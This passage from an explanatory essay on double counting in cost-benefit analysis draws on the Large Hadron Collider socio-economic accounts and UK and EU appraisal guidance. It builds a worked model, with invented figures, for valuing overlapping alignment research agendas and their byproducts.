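A funder can estimate what the whole line of research has achieved without settling this. They can value the faults that the monitors find, compared with a world without any of this research, and make no separate entries for superposition or sparse autoencoders.

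## How did the cost-benefit analysis of the Large Hadron Collider keep byproducts apart?

Economists have itemised the byproducts of one speculative research project, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The LHC is a 27-kilometre underground ring at CERN in which physicists accelerate particles to almost the speed of light and collide them. In 2012 they used it to discover the Higgs boson, the main missing piece of the existing theory of particles. Nobody knows whether the discovery will ever have a practical use. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) therefore leaves out any such use and values the collider's other outputs.

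### Sorting benefits by who receives them

The team followed its general framework and sorted the collider's benefits by who receives them. The recipients include students, firms, scientists, visitors, and taxpayers who never use the collider but may still be glad that the knowledge exists.

The analysis sorted benefits by who received them, which makes double counting easier to spot because a student's higher salary and a visitor's day out are plainly different gains. If the team had sorted by output, under headings such as "software" and "expertise", it could easily have entered one gain twice. The list of categories has to suit the project, though. *Social Benefits and Costs of Large Scale Research Infrastructures* (Florio and Sirtori, 2016) includes a further category for services to third parties, which an accelerator that treats cancer patients would need.

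The accounts cover 1993 to 2025, in 2013 euros. The last column gives the standard deviation, a measure of how widely each figure varied in the team's simulation (Forte 2016, *How Much Does a Collider Cost?*).

| Entry | Who gains | Average (€ billion) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Students and young researchers | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Technology spillovers | Suppliers and users of free software | 5.3 | 1.7 |
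| Public value of knowledge | Taxpayers | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Cultural effects | Visitors and media audiences | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Publications | Scientists outside the LHC | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Total benefit | | 16.4 | |
| Cost, excluding scientists' pay | | 13.5 | 0.4 |
| Net value | | 2.9 | 2.1 |

### What the simulation tested

The team gave each of the 19 uncertain quantities behind these figures, such as the number of students and the profit margins of suppliers, a range of possible values with probabilities attached. A computer then drew a value for each quantity and calculated the net value, 10,000 times. The average net value was €2.9 billion, and fewer than 9% of the runs showed a loss.

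The simulation shows how much the result depends on uncertain inputs, but it can't detect double counting. If two entries included the same €1 billion, all 10,000 totals would be about €1 billion too high, and the result would look just as reliable.

The draws also seem to treat the entries as unrelated. If they are, the standard deviation of the net value should be the square root of the sum of the entries' squared standard deviations. That is 2.1, the figure Forte reports. But a long recession might reduce both graduates' salaries and suppliers' profits, which would raise the chance of a loss above 9%. Florio, Sirtori and Forte (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the LHC to 2025 and Beyond*, list correlations between the variables as a subject for further research.

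### Cancelling papers against pay

Around 10,000 scientists work on the experiments at any time, and their papers have no market price. The team valued each paper at its production cost, which is mostly the scientists' pay. This made the papers worth as much as the pay, so the team left both out of the accounts. In its general framework, the team compares this to subsistence farming, where the food is worth the labour that went into it.

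This avoids counting the papers as a benefit without counting the pay as a cost. But a funder can't use it to tell whether the scientists' work is worth their pay. The US national accounts, which record research at its cost, have the same weakness.

The team did count papers by outside scientists that cite LHC papers, but only at part of their value. A typical paper in the model has 35 references, so the team credited the LHC with a thirty-fifth of the cost of each citing paper, or about €315. This is a crude way to avoid crediting one input with the whole of a later result. The team added another €99 for the three hours a scientist might spend reading the LHC paper before citing it. The €315 presumably already covers those hours, so this may be a small double count, but it hardly affects the total because publications make up only 2% of the benefits.

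### Counting only the extra salary

About 36,800 students and young researchers will have trained at the LHC by 2025. The team surveyed current and former trainees, and those who already had jobs thought the experience had raised their salary by 9.3% on average. The team added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees move into better-paid industries, and applied the resulting 11.8% premium to a 40-year career.

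The €5.5 billion for training covers only that premium. Dividing it by 11.8% suggests the full salaries are worth about €46 billion, more than three times the cost of the collider. An evaluator who credited the LHC with full salaries would have made almost any budget look worthwhile.

The estimate of the premium is still only as reliable as the survey. Florio and colleagues would have preferred to compare former trainees with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most trainees had arrived too recently for that. They note that the premium reflects reputation as well as skill, so part of it may benefit the trainee more than society, as a stronger résumé does.

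### Payments, suppliers and shared software

CERN pays part of the cost of the experiments that use its collider, so that money appears in both CERN's spending and the experiments' accounts. The team removed it from the experiments' accounts to avoid overstating the collider's cost.

The team treated suppliers' profits on their sales to CERN as part of the collider's cost. It counted only their profits on extra sales to other customers as a benefit. Suppliers can make these extra sales because of what they learn from demanding orders. In the central estimate, €100 of high-tech orders leads to €300 of extra sales elsewhere. At a profit margin of about 13%, those extra sales give a benefit of €39.

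The largest spillover comes from GEANT4, free software that simulates how particles pass through matter. It had cost about €35 million to develop by 2013, and its users include space agencies and hospitals as well as physicists. The team identified about fifty organisations that use GEANT4 routinely and valued it at what they would otherwise have spent on a similar program. But 38 of them had helped to write GEANT4, so the team credited those with smaller savings, assuming they had shared half the development cost equally, at about €0.46 million each.

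The team also adjusted its visitor figures, because it estimated an 80% overlap between people who visit the LHC experiments and people who visit CERN's permanent exhibitions. Adding the two attendance figures would have counted many trips twice.

### Setting unforeseeable uses to zero

New knowledge may turn out to be useful in ways that nobody can predict. Satellite navigation relies on Einstein's theories of relativity, but an economist in 1916 could not have put a price on that. The team calls the worth of such unforeseeable later uses *quasi-option value*. (This is broader than the OECD's use of the term, for the value of delaying a decision.)

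Florio and colleagues assume that the value of future applications is at least zero and enter it as zero. They expect this to understate the benefits, but prefer it to speculation. Their framework allows an exception if the evaluator is confident of predicting that value. Forte says more bluntly in his slides that anything that can't be estimated should be set to zero. He also mentions that the accounts leave out the World Wide Web, CERN's most famous invention.

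Forte displays, with a question mark, the claim that $3.8 billion spent on the Human Genome Project led to $796 billion of economic impact. The LHC accounts show a return of only about €1.20 for each €1 of cost, but a reader can see where that figure comes from.

### What the public survey measures

To value knowledge for its own sake, the team surveyed 1,027 university students in Italy, France, Spain and the UK. Each student read a one-page summary of the LHC and said whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year towards its research for 30 years. About 73% would pay something. The team applied the results to graduates in CERN's member states, with an allowance for other countries, and assumed that non-graduates would pay nothing.

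The team concedes that some students may have been thinking of future uses as well as knowledge for its own sake. In that case, the €3.2 billion includes some of the quasi-option value that the team meant to leave out. The separate entry for later uses is zero, so there is no double counting yet, but there would be if someone added an estimate for, say, medical applications without reducing the survey figure.

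The survey may also overlap with the cultural effects. A student who offers €2 a year may be looking forward to reading about the next discovery, and the cultural entry already includes time spent on news and websites. This is an inference from the method, and the team doesn't estimate the overlap.

The overlap can't be very large, however. Survey respondents could offer at most €60 each over the 30 years, so the survey could double-count at most €0.1 billion of the value of trips by the LHC's roughly 1.6 million visitors. Visits make up about 60% of the cultural entry, which leaves about €0.8 billion for everything else. Even if the survey double-counted all of that too, the collider's net value would still be about €2 billion.

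### Do the salary premium and the spillovers measure the same skills?

Suppose a young engineer learns to build superconducting magnets at CERN and then joins one of its suppliers. The training entry includes the engineer's higher salary, and the spillover entry includes the firm's higher profits. Both gains come from the same skill, so they look like a double count. The published accounts don't test for this, so the following analysis is inferred from how the team calculated the two figures.

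Gains in salary and gains in profit mostly don't overlap, because a firm's profit is what remains after it has paid its staff. If an engineer's skill brings in €10,000 a year and the firm pays €6,000 of that in extra salary, its profit rises by €4,000. Adding the two gives the correct total of €10,000.

The match isn't perfect, because the team didn't observe the suppliers' actual profits and payrolls. It estimated profits by multiplying CERN's orders by a sales ratio from older surveys and a typical profit margin. But supplier profits come to only about €2.0 billion, so even if the salary premium included all of them, the net value would fall to about €0.9 billion.

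Software savings are more likely to overlap with salaries, because the team didn't subtract any savings that employers pass on as pay. ROOT, another free program from CERN, has many users in finance, which also employs some former CERN researchers. Suppose a bank saves €1,500 a year on software because its new analyst knows ROOT, and adds €500 of that to the analyst's salary. The spillover entry then includes the full €1,500, and the training entry includes the €500 again. ROOT seems to account for only about €0.5 billion, so the possible error is small.

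The bigger problem with the software estimate is its baseline. The later analysis of CERN's upgrade counts 12 organisations that use GEANT4 without having helped to write it, and assumes that each saves the full development cost. Twelve programs at €35 million each would cost €420 million. But without GEANT4, these organisations could have shared the cost of a single replacement, in which case GEANT4 saved them only €35 million in total. The team puts the total saving from GEANT4 at about €2.8 billion, nearly as much as the collider's net value, so this assumption matters more than any of the overlaps above.

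### Critics of the LHC accounts

Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, doubts that one net figure can describe the LHC's value. In *Some remarks concerning the cost/benefit analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2016), he points out that its main product is basic knowledge, which is hard to value in money. CERN's founders also wanted the organization to bring nations together, and nobody has found a way to price that. Schopper considers the net value very uncertain but thinks the separate results for education and technology transfer can be very useful, which is a good reason to publish them alongside the net value.

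Schopper also finds it hard to separate the LHC from the rest of CERN. The team had to decide, for example, that half the cost of an older group of accelerators and 80% of CERN's visitors belonged to the LHC. If the evaluator of another CERN project attributed 40% of CERN's visitors to that project, the two shares would add up to 120%.

The LHC accounts also assume that the collider does no measurable harm. D'Adamo (2019), in *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, reworks them to include the risk of accidents, comparing the collider with nuclear power plants. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025), on CERN's proposed successor to the LHC, puts a value on the main environmental harms.

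### The upgrade and the next collider

CERN is upgrading the LHC to produce many more collisions. Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues (2022), in *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center*, use much of the earlier method, including the 11.8% premium. They also remove scientists' pay from the costs, and say they do so to avoid double counting. Unlike the original study, theirs includes a detailed forecast of what would happen without the upgrade, in which the LHC runs until its experiments end in 2031.

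| Million Swiss francs, 1993–2038 | With the upgrade | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 25,608 | 20,453 | 5,155 |
| Cost | 22,292 | 19,356 | 2,936 |
| Net value | 3,316 | 1,097 | 2,219 |
| Benefit ÷ cost | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.76 |

The first column covers the whole LHC programme since 1993. Anyone who added its net value to the €2.9 billion from the original study would count two decades of training, software and visits twice. Only the last column measures what the upgrade adds. CERN tells the public that each €1 spent on the upgraded collider returns €1.20, which is close to the ratio for the whole programme, but the relevant ratio for someone deciding whether to pay for the upgrade is 1.76.

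Even that ratio depends on what young researchers would otherwise do. Training provides 40% of the upgrade's extra benefit, but Bastianin and colleagues expect that without the upgrade these researchers would work on other CERN programmes or at other facilities. If they would earn about the same premium there, the ratio is too high.

The upgrade analysis is also less strict about benefits that nobody can measure. Bastianin and colleagues include an entry for future computing tools, although they say its impact is hard to quantify. They set it at twice the value of ROOT and vary it in their simulation from one to 45 times that value. The original study's rule would have set this entry to zero.

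The proposed Future Circular Collider would be several times larger than the LHC. Its 2025 feasibility report estimates the core benefits of the first phase at 24 billion Swiss francs, using a method that builds on the studies of the LHC and its upgrade. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) cites a model in which the new collider's measurable benefits exceed its costs by 35%, while CERN's public figure is 80%.

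Because one laboratory has three sets of accounts, the public value of knowledge could be counted more than once. A taxpayer who would pay €2 a year for the LHC, and another €2 if asked separately about its successor, might not pay €4 for both. To value the two colliders together, CERN would need to ask taxpayers about both in one question.

### Why the LHC accounts have no success branch

In Symmetry's *The value of basic research*, Forte explains why the team put no value on applications of the discoveries: "The main goal is priceless and therefore has no price attached." Because the analysis had no figure for success, the team could add up the byproducts without checking whether such a figure already included some of them.

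Discoveries do affect the accounts, because they lead to more papers. The original study assumes that the LHC will find nothing else important before 2025. The upgrade simulation allows for another surge of papers in 2031, like the one after the discovery of the Higgs boson. But publications are such a small part of the total that the extra papers barely affect the result.

An evaluator can't leave out an alignment agenda's goal so easily, because the goal is usually the main reason to fund the agenda. Suppose an evaluator applied the LHC method to Agenda A, the invented example, and its byproducts were worth 90 units whether or not it succeeded. The total would be 90 instead of the correct 181. If a funder then added 0.1 × 1,000 for the goal, the total would be 190, which double-counts the byproducts' value already included in the 1,000.

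## How can a modeller build an estimate in which nothing enters twice, and does it change decisions?

Suppose a funder has separate budgets for Agenda A, the programme that trains A's researchers, and Agenda B, whose researchers use A's concept. (All three and their figures are invented.) Each has its own spreadsheet. The total for A is 190 units, because its evaluator added all 90 units of byproducts to a figure for success that already included them. The total for the programme is 30 units, for researchers who are also counted in A's spreadsheet. The total for B is 120 units, of which 20 come from A's concept. The funder adds the three totals and gets 340.

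The correct total is 281 units, of which B would be worth 100 without A and A adds 181. The funder's total is 59 units (21%) too high. Of those 59 units, 9 come from embedded value, 30 from the trained researchers and 20 from the concept.

A single model of all three budgets avoids these errors. The modeller can build it in six steps.

### Step 1: Fix the baseline and the boundary

The boundary determines which budgets the model covers, here A, B and the programme. The baseline is the world in which the funder pays for none of them.

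*The Green Book 2026* calls the baseline "business as usual" and warns officials that it doesn't mean doing nothing. People and organisations keep pursuing their aims, and public bodies keep spending their existing budgets. Officials who understate how well business as usual would turn out will overstate the benefits of their proposal. By default, they assume that each new job goes to someone who leaves another one. A funder could start from the same assumption about A's ten trainees, and ask for evidence that they would have done less useful research elsewhere.

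The guidance also advises against setting the baseline to zero. When the funder is deciding only about A, the baseline includes B, which is worth 100 units by itself. Showing that 100 next to the total of 281 makes it harder to credit A with everything B achieves.

The example needs some assumptions:

- The 1,000 units for A's success include everything A leaves behind, including what the concept does for B.
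- The training yields nothing without A.
- B has a 12% chance of success with the concept and 10% without it, whether or not A reaches its own goal.
- The two goals are separate, so reaching both is worth the sum of their values.

### Step 2: List end states that exclude one another

An end state describes how everything in the model turns out. Exactly one end state will happen, so the chances of all the end states must add up to 100%. A and B can each succeed or fail, which gives four end states.

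The sum that produced 190 doesn't have this form. It gives success a 10% chance and byproducts a 100% chance, which add up to 110%. A total above 100% is a good reason to check what each line includes, though it isn't always a mistake, because the evaluator may already have excluded byproducts from the figure for success.

Real agendas can also succeed in part. Swerdlow, Teichmann and Young (2016) suggest that an analyst could assign probabilities to scenarios in which a project achieves none, 25% or 50% of its intended results. Their paper, *Economic Analysis of Research Infrastructure Projects in the Programming Period 2014-2020*, is guidance for JASPERS, a European body that advises on publicly funded projects. They prefer a continuous range of outcomes, but separate scenarios are easier to check for overlaps.

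### Step 3: Value each end state whole

For each end state, the evaluator estimates how much better that world would be than the baseline. The tool exists only once in any of these worlds, so an evaluator who pictures the whole world is unlikely to count it twice.

| End state (invented figures) | Chance | Value over the baseline | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both succeed | 1.2% | 980 + 1,000 = 1,980 | 23.76 |
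| Only A succeeds | 8.8% | 980 | 86.24 |
| Only B succeeds | 10.8% | 70 + 1,000 = 1,070 | 115.56 |
| Neither succeeds | 79.2% | 70 | 55.44 |
| Total | 100% | | 281 |

The concept's 20 units appear only through B's 12% chance of success, so A contributes 980 after a success and 70 after a failure.

This method becomes unwieldy as the portfolio grows, because each extra agenda doubles the number of end states. A funder with a large portfolio can reserve the joint table for agendas that share people, tools or concepts, and model the rest separately.

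### Step 4: Record each byproduct's user, use and line

Few evaluators can value a whole world without thinking about its parts, so the modeller also needs a register of byproducts. For each use of a byproduct, the register should list the one place in the model where its value is counted.

| Byproduct | Who uses it | What for | Where its value appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Engineers and auditors outside A | Finding faults | A's 980 and 70 |
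| Trained people | Their later employers | Extra research after A ends | A's 980 and 70; the programme's sheet refers to A |
| Concept | B's researchers | Raising B's chance of success | B's 12% |

Each use of a byproduct needs its own row and its own place in the model, so the modeller would add a second row if A's own successors also used the concept.

The previous edition of the UK Treasury's manual, *The Green Book (2022)*, has a template for a similar "benefits register". Each benefit gets a unique number, a description, a responsible official and a yearly value. The register's main purpose is to help officials check that a project delivers what it promised, so a research funder would need to add a field for other estimates that include the same benefit.

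### Step 5: Enter each saving once

A saving can appear as an extra benefit or as a lower cost. Agenda A costs 100 units and the training programme 20, as before. Suppose A can save 10 units by borrowing the programme's computers.

| How the modeller enters the saving (invented figures) | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a benefit | 191 | 120 | 71 | 1.59 |
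| As a lower cost | 181 | 110 | 71 | 1.65 |
| As both | 191 | 110 | 81 | 1.74 |

Either of the first two is correct, but they give different ratios. *The Green Book 2026* notes the same ambiguity with carbon emissions, where officials can treat a reduction as a benefit or an increase as a cost. The choice affects the ratio but not the net value. A funder who ranks agendas by their ratios should therefore use one convention for all of them.

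Payments between budgets need similar care. If the programme paid A 5 units to host trainees, A's income would equal the programme's expense, and the two together would be no richer. Officials may enter such a transfer on both sides or leave it out. Entering it on both sides moves the ratio towards 1, in this case from 1.51 to 1.49.

### Step 6: Calculate shared items together

The last step is to assign a single value to anything that several budgets produce jointly. *The Green Book 2026* illustrates this with a railway extension made up of separate projects for stations, track and signals. Passengers benefit only when all three work together. The guidance tells officials to leave the railway's benefits out of the appraisal of the signals, and says that giving the signals a share of them would be neither credible nor useful. Officials justify the railway once, as a whole, and then look for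 the best way to provide the signals.

A funder could do the same with A and its training programme. The funder would first decide whether the two together are worth their cost, and if so, would then look only for the cheapest programme that could supply suitable researchers. This avoids the dispute over Shapley shares, since nobody has to divide the 30 units.

The railway rule suits a funder who has already committed to every part, but a funder who might still drop the training programme needs to know its marginal value.

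### Where the 59 extra units came from

Sorting the funder's original sum by byproduct shows which ones caused the most trouble.

| Byproduct (invented figures) | Inside A's figure for success | A's separate entry | Another budget's entry | Sum | Correct value | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 4 | 40 | 0 | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Trained people | 3 | 30 | 30 | 63 | 30 | 33 |
| Concept | 2 | 20 | 20 | 42 | 20 | 22 |
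| Total | 9 | 90 | 50 | 149 | 90 | 59 |

(The first column weights each byproduct by the 10% chance of success, and assumes that it is worth the same after a success as after a failure.)

The trained people account for more than half of the excess, because they appear in three places. A funder with time for only one check should compare the lists of names.

### Checks on a finished model

Some checks are possible without rebuilding the model, but each can detect only certain errors.

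| Check (invented figures) | Correct model | The three spreadsheets | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A and recalculate | 281 falls to 100 | 340 falls to 150 | The 9 units of overlap within A's own estimate |
| Set A's chance of success to 100% | A is worth 1,000 | A is worth 1,090 | Overlaps between budgets |
| Raise the trained people's value by 10 wherever it appears | Total rises by 10 | Total rises by 21 | The concept, which is hidden in B's 12% |
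| Match names, software and papers across budgets | Each has one value | Ten people have two | Embedded value, and ideas that nobody wrote down |

The first check works only if the funder asks what the other budgets would achieve without A. Crossing out A's 190 leaves 150, but without A the programme would yield nothing and B would be worth 100. The difference of 50 consists of the 30 for the researchers and the 20 for the concept. In the correct model, removing A reduces the total from 281 to 100, so A adds 181.

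The funder could also calculate the loss from removing each budget in turn. Removing A loses 181 units and removing B loses 120. Removing the programme loses 30, if A's chance of success stays the same. These marginal values add up to 331, 50 more than the three budgets produce together. Correcting A's spreadsheet from 190 to 181 would therefore remove only 9 of the 59 double-counted units, and the funder would still have to stop adding the spreadsheets together.

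None of these checks would catch a mistake in the baseline. For example, a model that includes the trainees' later research only once, but at 50 units instead of the 30 that A adds, would pass every check. The checks also can't show whether the 1,000 leaves something out.

### What official guidance says about double counting

*The Green Book 2026* doesn't use the term "double counting", although several of its rules help to prevent it. An earlier edition, as quoted by the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, said in a passage on valuing wellbeing that "benefits or costs must not be double counted". The worry was that analysts might use two valuation methods for one effect, for instance by putting a price on better health and then adding the rise in life satisfaction it had caused.

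The UK government's guidance also prevents a form of double counting on the cost side. In an example from the 2022 edition, a civil engineering project has an estimated cost of £50 million. The team first adds 66% for optimism bias, which brings the cost to £83 million, and then reduces that percentage as it identifies and prices specific risks. Otherwise a risk such as difficult ground could enter the cost twice, once as a specific item and again as part of the general allowance. The 2026 edition keeps a similar rule.

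Someone evaluating an alignment agenda could make the same mistake with the chance of success. Suppose they lower A's chance from 15% to 10% because similar agendas have done worse than expected. If they then cut the whole estimate by a standard percentage to correct for optimism, they penalise A twice for those agendas' poor results.

European guidance on research projects is more specific about byproducts. Swerdlow and colleagues discuss research that aims to reduce environmental risks, which analysts can value through its outputs, such as publications and patents, or through the damage it prevents. Adding the two probably counts the benefits twice, because the outputs are how the research prevents the damage. An alignment evaluator has the same problem when adding the value of papers on a safety method to the value of preventing accidents with that method.

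Training is harder to count only once because the official rules can conflict. Under the European Commission's 2014 guide, analysts include benefits that arise after a project's time horizon, including former students' higher salaries, in its *residual value*, which is what the project is still worth at the end of the period under study. But Swerdlow and colleagues enter each student's extra salary for a whole career in the year of graduation, so they tell analysts to leave salaries out of the residual value. Either approach works alone, but an analyst who took one rule from each document would count the extra salary from the later years of every career twice.

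The JASPERS guidance doesn't cover every overlap. It values new companies by their profits and patents by their market price, but doesn't warn about companies that make their profits from one of the project's own patents. The patent's price presumably reflects some of those profits, so an analyst who follows both formulas could count them twice.

Swerdlow and colleagues wrote for projects funded between 2014 and 2020, and their paper is staff advice rather than official EU policy. JASPERS's *Economic Appraisal Vademecum 2021-2027* covers the next period. Britain was still working on its own guidance for research projects at the end of 2025. That December, the government awarded a contract for a study of appraisal methods to inform a supplement to the Green Book (Contracts Finder, 2025).

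### Does a nine-unit error change which agenda wins?

Agenda C, another invented project, has no byproducts and a 20% chance of a success worth 925 units, so its expected value is 0.2 × 925 = 185 units. It costs as much as A and the training programme together, and the funder can't afford both C and that pair.

Valuing A at 190 instead of the correct 181 moves it from below C to above it, but a funder who picks A as a result loses only 4 units. In general, the loss from overvaluing one option can't exceed the amount of the overvaluation, which here is 9 units.

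The overlap between budgets is more dangerous. A's spreadsheet and the programme's add up to 220 units, but the true total is 181. A funder who relied on them would wrongly choose A and the programme over any rival worth between 181 and 220 units, and could lose up to 39 units.

If the funder replaces A with C, B loses the concept and falls to 100, so the real choice is between 281 units with A and 285 with C. A funder who leaves B at 120 will compare 340 with 305, and A will seem 35 units better when it is 4 units worse.

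A difference of 4 units wouldn't settle the matter for UK officials. *The Green Book 2026* treats a ranking by net value or by ratio as a starting point, to weigh alongside risks and benefits that have no price. It also limits these figures to comparing ways of meeting the same objectives. A funder could reasonably say that A and C share the objective of safer AI, but might find it harder to compare A with a malaria project this way.

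### Isn't the chance of success far more uncertain?

A sceptic could reply that nobody knows whether A's chance of success is 5%, 10% or 20%. At 5%, A is worth 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 90 = 135.5 units. At 20%, it is worth 272. The difference is 136.5 units, about fifteen times the nine-unit error.

Values can be as uncertain as probabilities. The sources that Swerdlow and colleagues collected give average values per patent from €57,500 to €3 million, depending on the method and the patents studied. Switching from the lowest figure to the highest would multiply a patent's estimated value by about 52, while counting the patent twice would only double it.

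For a single choice between A and C, the sceptic is largely right. The Green Book defines a *switching value* as the point at which a changed assumption would reverse a decision. Here, the correct switching value is a 10.4% chance of success for A, above which A beats C. Counting the embedded value twice lowers it to 9.5%. The mistake therefore changes the decision only if the evaluator's estimate falls between these two figures, and few evaluators could defend an estimate that precise.

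But uncertainty about the chance of success doesn't bias the estimate up or down. If the evaluator thinks that 5% and 15% are equally likely, A is worth 135.5 in one case and 226.5 in the other, and the average is still 181. The mistaken method gives 140 and 240, which average 190, so it is still nine units too high.

The difference matters more for a funder with many agendas. Suppose there are 100 agendas like A, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 60 units. High and low guesses partly cancel, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of 600 units. Double counting adds 9 units to each estimate, or 900 in total. The random errors may not be independent, because the same evaluators may be too hopeful about every agenda. Optimism would then be the bigger problem, but double counting would still add 900 units.

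Double counting also favours agendas with byproducts over agendas without them. An agenda with a 10% chance of a success worth 1,810 units, and no byproducts, is worth 181, the same as A. If the evaluator double counts A's byproducts in the usual way, the estimate for A rises to 190 and the other stays at 181. Applicants who notice this have a reason to list as many byproducts as they can, including people and tools that other budgets also claim.

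This error is also quick to fix. Comparing two staff lists takes an afternoon and would remove 30 of the 59 excess units in this example, while finding out whether A's true chance is 5% or 20% may take years of research, if anyone can do it at all.

### Could omitted byproducts cancel the error?

Omitting byproducts makes an estimate too low, which could offset double counting. If A left a fourth byproduct worth 10 units after a failure, and the 1,000 already covered its value after a success, the correct total would be 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190, which happens to equal the mistaken estimate.

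Omissions also occur outside alignment research. Swerdlow and colleagues give no formula for the benefit of freely available knowledge to outside firms, because they expect it to be hard to measure. This benefit could be considerable. According to DSIT, the UK's science department, each £1 of grants from the innovation agency Innovate UK brings the firms that receive it an average of £3 in benefits. That figure excludes what other firms learn from the work.

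Even so, a funder can't rely on double counting and omission to cancel, because they tend to affect different agendas. An evaluator who lists byproducts carefully omits fewer but has more entries to double count, while one who lists none may have omitted a lot. Suppose C has byproducts worth 20 units after a failure that its evaluator never listed. C is then worth 0.2 × 925 + 0.8 × 20 = 201 units, 20 more than A is worth. The funder's estimates, 190 for A and 185 for C, still put A ahead, so the omission makes the ranking error worse.

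A better remedy for omissions is to estimate them openly. The funder can add a line for unlisted byproducts to every agenda's estimate, including those whose applicants didn't mention any, and test how large that value would have to be to change the decision. If C has no byproducts, A's estimate exceeds C's once A's unlisted byproducts are worth more than about 4.4 units after a failure. That is about a twentieth of the 90 units for A's listed byproducts, so the funder should look for unlisted ones before rejecting A.
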